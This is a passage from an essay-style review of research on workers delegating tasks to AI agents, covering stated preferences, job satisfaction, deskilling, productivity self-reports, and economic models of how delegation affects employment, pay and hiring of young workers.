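| 20 points higher | No | −117 |
| 20 points higher | Yes | −61 |

These amounts don't include what the adolescents would want for accepting the higher risk itself. They liked working with more AI when it didn't come with a greater risk to the occupation, and disliked it when it did. If a survey doesn't mention the risk, two people with the same preferences can give opposite answers because they assume different levels of risk. But the choices were hypothetical, and using AI for a task is not the same as handing the task to an agent. Adults with mortgages may also care more about the risk than 15-year-olds do.

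In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 379 people on Prolific a real choice between writing a short essay or story alone for $3 and writing it with ChatGPT for a different amount, between $1.50 and $4.50. Participants watched a video about the tool, chose an offer and then did the job on those terms. On average, they would give up $0.85 of the $3 to have ChatGPT write the first draft.

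But people who wrote with ChatGPT's drafts were less satisfied with the experience and the result. They may still have chosen well if they cared more about finishing sooner than about enjoying the writing, but their dissatisfaction shows that even a choice involving real money can be a poor guide to how people will feel afterwards. The experiment also used an early version of ChatGPT, and nobody's long-term job was at stake.

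Another method is to let people bid for an agent. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses a procedure that economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method:

1. Each person states the most they would pay to use the AI tool.
2. The researchers draw a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person pays that price, not their bid, and gets the tool. Otherwise they keep their money and go without.

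Honest bidding is the best strategy, because someone who bids too high could end up with a tool that costs more than it is worth to them, and someone who bids too low could miss a bargain. Wheeler and colleagues only asked people what they would pay for an automated service, so respondents had no such incentive to be honest. The median answer was $10 for a single use, but one person said $200,000.

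Researchers can also give people an agent and count how often they use it. In the negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players used an AI advisor in 414 of 729 cases, an AI that negotiated for them in 362, and an AI coach in 326. Players therefore often delegated fully, but they used the advisor more. Their jobs were not at stake, so workers may choose differently.

These methods also have problems. Feld, Nagy and Osman (2020), in *Comparing Methods to Estimate Valuations of Job Attributes*, found that job seekers in Egypt put very different values on the same benefits depending on how the researchers asked. They recommend checking hypothetical answers against real choices. In another experiment, in *Job Ads as Signals*, many German workers valued a public transport pass at more than twice its market price. Advertising the pass also changed what workers believed about other features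 of the job. Including an AI agent in a job offer could have a similar effect if applicants take it as a sign that the employer is modern or that layoffs are coming.

A bank could avoid much of this guesswork by running a trial among its own credit analysts. It could ask them which tasks they want to delegate, give a randomly chosen half of the analysts an agent for three months, and then ask everyone again. The analysts with the agent could then choose between keeping it and taking a small bonus, which would vary from person to person. The bank would have to guarantee everyone's job and pay during the trial, or some analysts would have reason to hide how useful the agent was. It could then ask the analysts what they would choose without that guarantee.

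## Whether delegating unwanted tasks makes work better

Even a perfect survey of which tasks workers want to delegate would not show that delegating them would make workers better off. A credit analyst, for example, has to imagine a working week without calculating financial ratios, and may imagine it wrongly.

### Wanting the wrong thing

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, asked 78 working adults at random moments over a week what their experience was like. They studied "flow", which people experience when a difficult activity makes full use of their skills. The great majority of flow happened at work. Except for relaxation and motivation, every measure of the quality of people's experience depended more on whether they were in flow than on whether they were working or at leisure. Yet people were more motivated during leisure, however good or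 bad the experience was.

People often seem to wish they were somewhere else during some of their best hours. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call it "miswanting" when we want things that we won't like as much as we expect. The logistics analysts in WORKBank may be an example. They were keen to delegate predicting how a supply operation will run, but if that is their most demanding task, it may also be their most absorbing.

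The 1989 study only weakly supports this worry, because it compared work with leisure rather than comparing different work tasks. Wanting to relax also isn't a mistake, even if harder activities are more absorbing. Most of the tasks people want to delegate are record-keeping and scheduling, which probably produce little flow. The study could even be a reason to delegate them, if something more demanding replaces them.

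A worker's wish to delegate a task can also mislead when they are right that delegating it would help them. Imagine a call-centre worker who hates complaint calls because the company allows only four minutes for each and no refunds. They would like an agent to take the calls, and their day would probably improve if it did. But with ten minutes and the power to give refunds, they might want to keep the calls. Philosophers call a preference shaped by poor options an "adaptive preference". Jon Elster compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

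Ghia and colleagues found that people want to delegate tasks they consider pointless. This may partly reflect such wishes, since employers often make tasks pointless. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of US adults, 60% agreed that workers must adapt themselves rather than expect outside help. Someone who believes this may ask for a tool that makes a bad job bearable without considering whether the job could change.

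But people could use this argument to discount any wish. For example, a worker who wants to keep a dull task may have learned to like it for lack of anything better. If researchers suspect that the call-centre worker's wish is an adaptation to the current job, they should ask what the worker would want with longer calls and the power to give refunds, instead of guessing.

### Does AI reach the enjoyable tasks first?

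Workers could also lose tasks they like and never wanted to delegate. Jaspreet Ranjit and colleagues studied this risk in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*. They asked 202 US workers 33 questions about what their tasks meant to them, such as whether a task made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. The answers covered 171 tasks. The researchers then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by having a language model, GPT-4o, answer as if it were a worker in each occupation.

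Tasks with high exposure to AI scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. For example, creating a first layout as an art director was more exposed than counselling students about their personal problems. Ranjit and colleagues argue that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

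The exposure index links tasks to AI patents, and a task counts as exposed if it scores above the 75th percentile. Patents are an imperfect guide to what AI will do at work, because some patented inventions never become working products and office workers use general chatbots for many things that nobody has patented. An exposed task also isn't necessarily lost to AI. For example, an art director could still sketch the layout and use AI only to try out variations.

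The simulated ratings are a bigger weakness. Agreement among human raters was 0.634, where 1 would be perfect, and adding GPT-4o as another rater raised it to 0.742. As a check, Ranjit and colleagues shuffled the model's ratings among the tasks. Adding the shuffled ratings still raised agreement by 0.079, almost three quarters of the original gain of 0.108. The model's ratings contained some information about the tasks, but much less than the original gain suggests.

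When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, six of the seven differences between exposed and less exposed tasks remained, but the difference in creativity did not. The claim that AI mainly reaches creative tasks therefore depends on GPT-4o's estimates of how workers see them. The results for happiness and freedom are more reliable, but the differences may be small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

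They also asked the workers how an AI system that helped with their tasks should behave, and asked 197 developers how they would design it. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, while developers wanted it to be polite. They differed clearly on this in 16 sectors, by an average of about 1.6 points out of 5. Workers also preferred tolerant and practical systems, and developers preferred strict and imaginative ones. For example, an engineer with a broken production line wants a short checklist rather than long, polite speculation. Both groups wanted systems that users could challenge. Most of the developers worked in software, data or IT and joined through Prolific, so they may not be typical of the teams that design commercial agents.

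If AI does reach the enjoyable tasks first, that is a reason to ask workers which tasks they want to keep. In WORKBank, workers in arts and design said they didn't want to delegate most of their tasks, and a developer who followed their wishes would leave those tasks alone. Tasks that people gladly give up and then miss are harder cases for Shao and colleagues.

### Satisfaction and motivation

How much control people keep seems to affect whether they enjoy working with AI. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story on their own and then another with ChatGPT 3.5. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

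- **Approving:** the AI chose the idea and did the outline, draft and editing, and the student could only accept or reject the results.
- **Planning:** the student chose the idea and outlined the story, and the AI wrote and edited it.
- **Collaborating:** the student and the AI worked together throughout.

All three took about the same time, but the students who only approved were the least satisfied. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". These students also rated the process as less flexible than writing alone (4.31 out of 7, down from 5.10), although the difference between the groups in how much this rating changed could be due to chance. Approving also reduced story quality by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with collaborating, after adjusting for how well each student wrote alone.

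This is a warning against designing agents that leave people with nothing to do but approve the output. But few writers want to hand over a whole story, and the instructions barred the approving group from contributing ideas. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that this arrangement may suit routine work that gives people no satisfaction. For example, a payroll clerk may be happy to approve a corrected payslip.

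Delegating a task might also make the remaining ones less enjoyable. Wu and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,500 participants, who did tasks such as writing a Facebook post. Fortune (2025) reported that using generative AI for one task reduced participants' desire to do a task without it. Their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. A credit analyst who spends the morning with an agent might therefore find the afternoon's phone calls duller. The experiments can't show whether people would get used to this after a few months.

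A widely discussed 2024 paper from MIT claimed that AI made materials scientists more productive but less satisfied. MIT has since disowned the paper, so it isn't reliable evidence for either claim.

### Where the saved time goes

The most common reason workers in WORKBank gave for wanting to delegate a task was to free up time for higher-value work. To find out what happens to time freed this way, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though about half of them saved almost no time.

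People who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly used the saved time to rest during the working day. On average, users spent an extra 1.3 percentage points of their work time not working, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. That is well short of the time they saved, and some of the remainder may have gone to other tasks. People spent a larger share of their time on work they found fulfilling in some occupations, and a smaller share in others.

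Satisfaction rose slightly with the time saved. On a scale from −5 to +5, each extra 1% of time saved went with an increase of 0.039 points, even among people whose output changed by the same amount. For someone who saved the average 3.8%, that makes

0.039 × 3.8 ≈ 0.15 points

A worker who saved 20% of their time could expect a gain of about 0.8 points if the relationship held that far. These figures are self-reported, and people who like AI may overestimate both how much time it saves and how much it improves their job.

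Danish workers, by contrast, seem to have spent most of the time they saved on other work rather than leisure, according to evidence cited in *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces. About 8% of chatbot users there had entirely new tasks because of AI, and 17% did in workplaces where the employer actively promoted it. The two countries may differ because workers can keep saved time for rest only if their employer doesn't notice or doesn't mind. An employer who introduces the tool is more likely to expect something in return.

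AI can also make the working day more intense. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked software developers at a company with a "2x mandate". After they adopted AI, their days with any recorded work rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. At the level of AI use they had reached by April 2026, they were active on 13% more days and submitted 59% more code changes per active day.

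These numbers probably exaggerate the increase in working hours, because every extra code change leaves another timestamp. A developer who checks an agent's work for five minutes at 10 p.m. counts as active that evening. Still, a job that used to end at six and now requires a quick check at ten is worse for many people, even if total hours hardly change. The mandate may also have contributed, since managers who want more output can fill the time the AI saves with more work.

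Checking AI output also takes time. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports two rounds of a survey about Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a research organisation, with 106 and then 90 responses. Scientists were more positive in the second round about how much Copilot reduced their workload. But the paper also cites interviews from another Copilot trial, in which correcting and verifying the results could cancel out the time saved, especially on complex or specialised tasks.

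Some workers may be better off without an AI assistant even when their colleagues benefit from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which AI made the best performers slower to respond, and more of their customers immediately contacted support again. Other studies of customer support have found larger gains for less experienced staff. An employer who requires everyone to use the same assistant could therefore make the work worse for workers who were already good at it.

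### Losing a skill by not using it

An analyst who stops calculating ratios may lose the habit of noticing when one looks odd. This does little harm unless the analyst has to check the agent's work, manage without it, or apply for a job at a bank that doesn't have one.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

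That is a worrying drop, but the study wasn't randomised. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

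| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear lasting gain or loss of skill in either group.

They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. That is plausible, but the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian result is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be almost as large in relative terms as the fall in Poland.

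The effect on trainees could be different. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

In all of these studies the doctors still did the examination themselves, so they kept practising. An analyst who hands over the ratios completely gets no practice, and a new analyst who has never calculated them may not learn to recognise a suspicious one. The colonoscopy results therefore offer only limited reassurance about full delegation.

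### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge even how much time a tool saves them. In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later update (METR, 2026). Yet the programmers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

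The slowdown is no longer a good guide to what AI does for programmers. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so a small slowdown is still possible in both groups.

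METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took. METR (2026) nevertheless concluded in its February progress report that newer models speed programmers up materially.

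Better tools do not make self-reports more trustworthy. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed programmers down. The survey and the trial involved different people, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work.

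The programmers who refused to work without AI may have had good reasons unrelated to speed. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone who would rather supervise an agent for two hours than concentrate hard for an hour and a half loses half an hour but may have a more pleasant afternoon. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI made them faster becomes a problem if it led them to agree to more work.

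### Who would judge better?

Workers make mistakes about their own working lives, but other people wouldn't necessarily choose better for them. Employers can see how much people produce more easily than how the day feels, and they benefit when saved time turns into extra work. Researchers can measure flow, satisfaction or rest, but they still have to decide which matters most, and a worker may reasonably disagree. Timing programmers can reveal that they are slower than they think, but no measurement can show that a payroll clerk finds correcting old errors more interesting than it feels to them.

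In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 62% of US adults expected most available jobs to become dull and unfulfilling because of AI. Yet 66% of workers were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. These views are compatible, because a tool can help someone now even if the same technology eventually makes most jobs worse.

Mistakes also do less harm if workers can take a task back. After a month without the ratios, the credit analyst knows what has filled the time. If it is chasing people who cannot pay, the analyst can ask to have the ratios back. This works only if the bank agrees, hasn't reorganised the department around the agent, and hasn't promised the extra hours to the collections team.

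Developers can make delegation easier to reverse. Ranjit and colleagues suggest letting workers turn AI on or off for each stage of a task, and giving them an option such as "I want to do this part myself". An analyst could also calculate the ratios for one application in ten by hand, which would maintain the skill and catch some of the agent's errors. This would take extra time, which a bank that is short of staff may not want to spend.

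Some delegation is much harder to undo. If the whole department hands over the ratios and the bank stops teaching them to new analysts, after a few years there may be nobody left who could take the task back. A bank should want better evidence than a high survey score before making that decision.

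## What delegating tasks does to jobs and pay

If all the analysts at a bank delegate calculating financial ratios to AI agents, the bank could approve more loans, employ fewer analysts or give the same people different work. Its choice depends partly on how many more customers would come if the service became cheaper.

### How many workers a cheaper service needs

Take a firm that prepares tax returns, and suppose for now that the whole price of a return pays for the preparers' time. An agent that costs nothing takes over a share s of that time.

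1. Each return now needs (1 − s) times as much labour as before.
2. Competition makes the firm cut its price in proportion, to (1 − s) times the old price.
3. Customers buy more. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how much more: if ε is 2, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 2%. If ε is the same at every price, sales change by the factor (1 − s)^(−ε).
4. The labour the firm needs is the number of returns times the labour per return, so it changes by the factor

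(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−ε) = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

The table shows the result when the agent takes over a quarter of the work (s = 0.25).

| ε | Returns sold | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 times as many | 0.87 times as much |
| 1 | 1.33 times as many | the same |
| 2 | 1.78 times as many | 1.33 times as much |

Employment grows if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, however much of the work the agent does. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm will keep one worker.

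Elasticity matters more when s is larger. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it. By the formula, everyone keeps their job only if ε is at least 1, meaning here that customers buy at least ten times as much. If ε were 0.5, the firm would need only about a third of its staff.

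### When the formula goes wrong

The formula relies on several assumptions, some of which make the agent look better than it is. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping s at 0.25 and ε at 2, the most hopeful case above.

| Change | Price | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −25% | +33% |
| Checking the agent's work uses up two fifths of the time saved | −15% | +18% |
| The agent costs a tenth of what the labour for a return used to cost | −15% | +4% |
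| The preparers' time makes up only a third of the price | −8% | −11% |
| The firm keeps its old price | 0 | −25% |

The effect on jobs also depends on how much of the price pays for labour. Suppose credit analysts' pay makes up 2% of what borrowers pay for a loan. An agent that saves a quarter of the analysts' time then makes loans only 0.5% cheaper. Even with ε at 2, borrowing would rise by only 1%, and the bank would need 24% fewer analysts. The bank might still attract customers by deciding faster, which the formula leaves out.

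The formula also assumes that ε stays constant, which is unrealistic when prices fall a long way. With s at 0.9 and ε at 2, the tax firm would sell a hundred times as many returns, even though most people need only one a year. An estimate of ε from past price changes of a few percent is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an agent does most of the job.

If the firm has to raise pay to attract more preparers, the price falls less and the firm hires fewer people than if pay stayed the same. Pay could also fall. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) finds that automation causes larger wage losses because it targets tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

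Finally, s includes only the time that the employer gets back. Korean workers who used generative AI rested for part of the time they saved, and an hour of rest neither lets the firm employ fewer people nor makes tax returns cheaper. So, at least until the employer notices, workers who can keep some of the saved time are partly protected from the effect on jobs.

### Why it matters which task goes

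A tax preparer could spend a quarter of their time either scheduling appointments or working out whether a client owes tax in two countries. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but delegating these tasks may well have opposite effects on pay.

Autor and Thompson (2025) observe in *Expertise* that workers in an occupation must be able to do every task that machines don't do. The hardest of those tasks therefore determines who can take the job. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so pay rises and fewer people qualify.

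Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed greatly. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Computers took over much of that and left them with more problem-solving, which needs specialised knowledge. Stock and inventory clerks used to compute prices and check stock against specifications. Computers took over much of that too, leaving mostly counting, stocking and weighing. The hourly wages in the table are adjusted for inflation.

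| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' total earnings (the number of workers multiplied by their average wage) fell by about 5% per hour worked across the whole economy between 1980 and 2018, although their pay alone would suggest that computers had been good for them. Inventory clerks' total earnings more than doubled on the same measure. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes an extreme version of what happened to accounting clerks, in which labour income collapses because few human jobs are left, even though average pay in those jobs holds up or rises.

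Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing the tasks in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with those in O*NET in 2018. They used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings, then identified the tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. By 2018, for instance, file clerks no longer punched data onto cards but entered it into computers.

They gave a task a high expertise score if its description used words that are rare in ordinary reading and belong to a narrow field. This measure is crude, and it gives some managers low scores because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency". But it predicts pay, even among occupations whose workers have similar levels of education.

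When the average expertise required by an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. When the number of tasks rose by 10% and their average expertise stayed the same, pay was about 3% higher and employment about 14% higher.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also tried to isolate the effect of computers. They calculated how the expertise of each occupation would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks after 1977, and used that to predict changes in pay and employment. The predictions worked well for pay, but they worked for employment only when Autor and Thompson left out four occupations where it had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They explain the exclusion by saying that their model assumes every job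 has some simple tasks that no machine can do. That may be a fair reason to leave these occupations out of a test of the model, but it means the result offers no reassurance to people whose whole job an agent might do.

The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because they became so productive that customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted, as in the formula when ε is below 1. Autor and Thompson assume ε is above 1 in every occupation, but admit that this alternative is plausible.

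Most of the tasks that workers want to delegate are record-keeping and scheduling, which are usually among the parts of a job that require less expertise. If the pattern continues, delegating them should make the job better paid and harder to get. A tax preparer who stays in the job would benefit, but someone who would have started by booking appointments and learned the rest over time may not be hired.

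The preparer who stays may not earn more, though. Average pay in an occupation can rise because its less skilled members leave, even if nobody gets a raise. Autor and Thompson think raises and departures both increased average pay, but they can't say how much each contributed.

Some workers want to delegate the expert part of their job. Logistics analysts were keen to have AI predict how a supply operation will run, and very reluctant to have it contact vendors. If analysts are hard to replace because they can make these predictions, handing the predictions to AI and leaving vendor contact to the analysts would open the job to people with less training and probably lower its pay. The analysts would then have chosen to keep the tasks they enjoy over the ones that support their salaries. That could be a reasonable choice, but they answered the survey without being told they might be making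 it.

### When one task depends on another

The analysis so far assumes that the remaining tasks are worth the same whether or not an agent does the others. But a good risk judgment is worth little if the ratios behind it are wrong. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

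Imagine a job with four tasks, and a worker who spends a quarter of the day on each. Call the quality of each task 1, so the value of the day's work is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Quality is proportional to the time the worker spends on a task. If an agent does one task with quality θ, the worker can spend a third of the day on each of the others, which raises their quality to 4/3. The value of the day's work is then

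θ × (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37θ

The agent therefore makes the whole job more productive if its quality is above 0.42, even though the person did that task much better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Now suppose the agent can do any of the four tasks. The table compares a worker who spends the whole day on one task, doing it at quality 4, to an agent that does all four.

| Agent's quality on each task | Value with a person on one task | Value with the agent alone | What the person adds |
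|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

As the agent improves from 1 to 3, the person becomes nine times as valuable, because their one task multiplies the value of three better ones. When the agent reaches 4, the firm no longer needs the person. If their pay had risen with each earlier version of the agent, they would have had good reason to welcome the version that replaced them.

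The value a person adds is the most the firm would pay them, and actual pay could be much lower. The numbers also depend heavily on assuming that four times as much attention makes the work four times as good. More preparation may help a lot in a difficult negotiation, but a payroll clerk who already corrects every error can't do much with an extra two hours.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. This is true while some task still needs a person. But an average of past effects could understate the harm from automating the last task, because the worker's value peaks shortly before that happens and then disappears.

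The employer's incentives also change when few tasks remain. Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm spends that money and still has to pay the worker. If it was the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Firms should therefore try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks, so Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores.

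An employer may also automate a task that a person does better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, firms can give AI several consecutive steps without a person in between. Suppose an agent gathers a borrower's accounts, calculates the ratios and fills in the application. An analyst may be better at comparing the borrower with similar firms, but then somebody has to read the agent's work, make the comparison and hand it back. To avoid those extra steps, the bank might let the agent make the comparison too.

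*Workflows and Automation* considers tasks that teach people how to do related ones. An analyst may keep calculating some ratios even when an agent could calculate them all, because the practice helps them judge risk. In this model, automating the first few related tasks hardly changes output, and most of the gain comes when the agent takes over the rest. A trial of an agent that does one small task could therefore find almost no effect on output or jobs, and be a poor guide to what happens when an agent does most of the related tasks.

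### What each worker gains and everyone may lose

A tax preparer who delegates a quarter of the work might finish early, take on more clients or impress the boss. If all ten preparers in an office do the same, they free up two and a half jobs' worth of work.

Firms face a similar problem. The first firm to cut its price can take customers from its rivals, so its own ε is higher than the industry's. Suppose ε is 3 for a single firm and 0.5 for the whole industry. If the agent takes over a quarter of the work, the first firm to use it needs 78% more labour, and its staff would see the agent creating jobs. But once every firm has the agent and charges the same lower price, the industry needs 13% less labour than before the agent.

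Refusing the agent doesn't help workers much either. A firm that kept its old price would charge a third more than its rivals and lose more than half its customers. Its preparers would keep the tasks they wanted, but many would have no customers to do them for. Workers could avoid this only by agreeing together on matters such as how fast to bring in the agent or how to use the time it saves.

Delegation may hurt people who would otherwise have been hired, rather than the workers who delegated. In a hypothetical industry with 100,000 preparers, of whom 10,000 leave each year, firms could get down to 87,000 without laying anyone off by not hiring for about 16 months. All 100,000 could have said in a survey that they wanted the agent, been right about how it would change their day, and still be happy with it two years later.

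WORKBank asked people only about tasks they had done, so it would have missed those hoping to become preparers. This is a sensible way to find out what a task is like, but it leaves out everyone who will need that task to get a first job. Firms often give routine work to beginners, partly because it is easy to check. If experienced staff give it to an agent, the firm has less reason to hire a beginner.

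Each firm has a reason to keep training beginners, since it will need experienced people later. But training is expensive and beginners may leave, so every firm would prefer to hire people trained elsewhere. Training becomes more expensive when there are fewer routine tasks for beginners to do while they learn.

### Young workers since 2022

The largest body of evidence on whether this is happening comes from ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at the same firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

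There was no sign of mass unemployment. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. In exposed occupations it was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others:

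1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

The 19% figure is a gap, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations didn't become more likely to leave or lose their jobs compared with other young workers. This is consistent with employers reducing their staff by replacing fewer of the people who left. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in some of the most exposed jobs.

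Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to separate automation from augmentation. They used data from Anthropic in which Claude had sorted its conversations with people by whether they substituted for the person's work or complemented it. For each occupation, they calculated how common each kind of use was and compared that with the change in employment.

In occupations where automating use of AI was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with employment growth about 2.4 points higher. Newer data on how people use Claude gave similar results.

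This finding is the most worrying one for anyone who wants to build what workers ask for. Someone who tells a chatbot to write a whole report is probably delegating willingly, and that request counts as automating use. But the index records how people in an occupation use Claude, and the job losses might be unrelated to that use. An employer who thinks AI can do a beginner's work might stop hiring beginners, however the existing staff use it.

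The gap itself may not be entirely due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and discuss several reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Since mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed group has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and 13 of those points only undo the boom.
- Exposed jobs tend to need a degree. Comparing the most and least exposed groups directly gives a difference of 18 points, but it shrinks to 9 after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. That might mean something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.
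- The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in a large government survey, which is small enough to be chance, and 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, and disagree most about education, health and public administration.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The pattern remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, and rising interest rates don't account for it. The pandemic boom was over by late 2022, yet the gap kept growing for more than three years. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. AI probably explains part of the gap, at least in office work, but nobody yet knows how much.

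In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. They found that using chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and they ruled out effects larger than 1%. The study measured actual use, which is better than inferring it from an occupation's tasks. But it ended before agents could do long pieces of work alone, and firms may hire fewer beginners even if their current workers' hours haven't changed.

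### Novices with an assistant

The fall in young people's employment seems to conflict with one of the best-known findings about AI at work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies to customers, which workers could use, change or ignore. On average, workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most, improving in both speed and quality. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

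This was augmentation, and it helped beginners. Yet in the payroll data, customer support is one of the occupations where young people's employment has fallen substantially. Employment of older customer-service staff stayed fairly stable or grew, according to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

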